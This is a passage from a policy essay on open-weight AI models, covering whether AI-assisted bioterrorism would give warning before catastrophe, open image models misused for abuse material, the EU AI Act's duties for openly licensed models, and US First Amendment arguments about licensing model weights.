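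The chance of a warning depends heavily on how fast effectiveness grows. If noticeable attacks happen at random at a rate of r per year, and the period between the two levels lasts w years, the chance of at least one warning is 1 − e^(−rw). Going from 2 to 1,000 takes about nine doublings, so the period would last three years if effectiveness doubled every four months. The chance of a warning would then be 45% with one attack every five years and 95% with one a year. If effectiveness doubled only once a year, even the lower attack rate would give an 83% chance. These attack rates are invented, but Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and the higher frequency would raise the chance of a warning.

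However, an early improvement might be too small for anyone to notice. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one. The attack then succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A model that raises the chance per step to 54% doubles the success rate, but only to about two in 1,000. At 90% per step, the attack succeeds 35% of the time. Failed attempts could still be a warning if police caught the attackers and learned that AI had helped them, though a model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no records with a provider.

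The anthrax example is also too reassuring, because anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person. The first successful attack with a contagious virus could be catastrophic.

Even a clear warning might not lead to a ban. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Despite this serious harm, developers have continued to publish open image and video models. Bioterrorism would probably frighten governments more, but Alexander's prediction that they would react at once is far from certain. A ban would also leave downloaded copies in circulation, so to prevent a catastrophe it would have to come before anyone published a model capable of causing one.

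Özcan and colleagues oppose waiting and want safeguards now to prevent a major incident. They argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and they fear that a single such incident could end openness altogether. Alexander expects much the same public reaction, but he would let it happen.

Alexander's political argument may hold even if his assumption about small harms is wrong. More than a hundred companies signed the July letter in favour of open weights, and he thinks a campaign for a ban would fail and use up goodwill that safety advocates need elsewhere. But he doesn't object to otherwise good policies that happen to restrict open weights. Mandatory testing could be one of them, and it would give governments some warning without an attack having to happen first.

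### The legal position in Europe and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, an open licence does not exempt the developer of a powerful model from safety duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as MAIAM notes. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A developer could run adversarial tests with prompts alone, so it is unclear from this description whether the tests must include fine-tuned copies.

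Özcan and colleagues describe the Act's Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, as voluntary guidance on how to comply. Because developers can hardly monitor a model after publishing its weights, the Code focuses on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users. Someone who alters a model enough to significantly change its capabilities, generality or systemic risk can become its legal provider, with duties of their own. This rule may work for a company that sells an altered model, but it is hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader.

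In the United States, a rule requiring developers to get a licence before publishing weights could be a prior restraint if weights count as speech under the First Amendment. Prior restraints are government controls on speech before it happens, and courts are very suspicious of them.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly work as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It suggests that a licensing system could borrow from the systems used to approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants, though it would still have to stay within constitutional limits.

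Others would give AI models more protection. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' moderation of posts as editorial judgement. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) uses the same case to argue that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about training data, alignment and guardrails. If so, a developer might argue that the weights express those choices. The counterargument is that a file can result from expressive choices and still function mainly as part of a machine.

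*Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter Eternally Radical Idea, called the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models a prior restraint or a licensing system, and criticised the government for not identifying the threat or its own legal authority. The order concerned access to hosted models, so it doesn't show how a court would treat the publication of weights.

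In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court required such protections for film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), ruling that censors had to approve a film quickly or go to court themselves to stop it. A licensing office for weights could follow similar rules, with published criteria and a deadline for each decision.

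If a court applied strict scrutiny, the government would need a compelling reason for a restriction and would have to use the least restrictive means that works. To defend a general ban on publishing frontier weights, it would have to show that mandatory tests, a delay or the removal of dangerous knowledge would not be enough.
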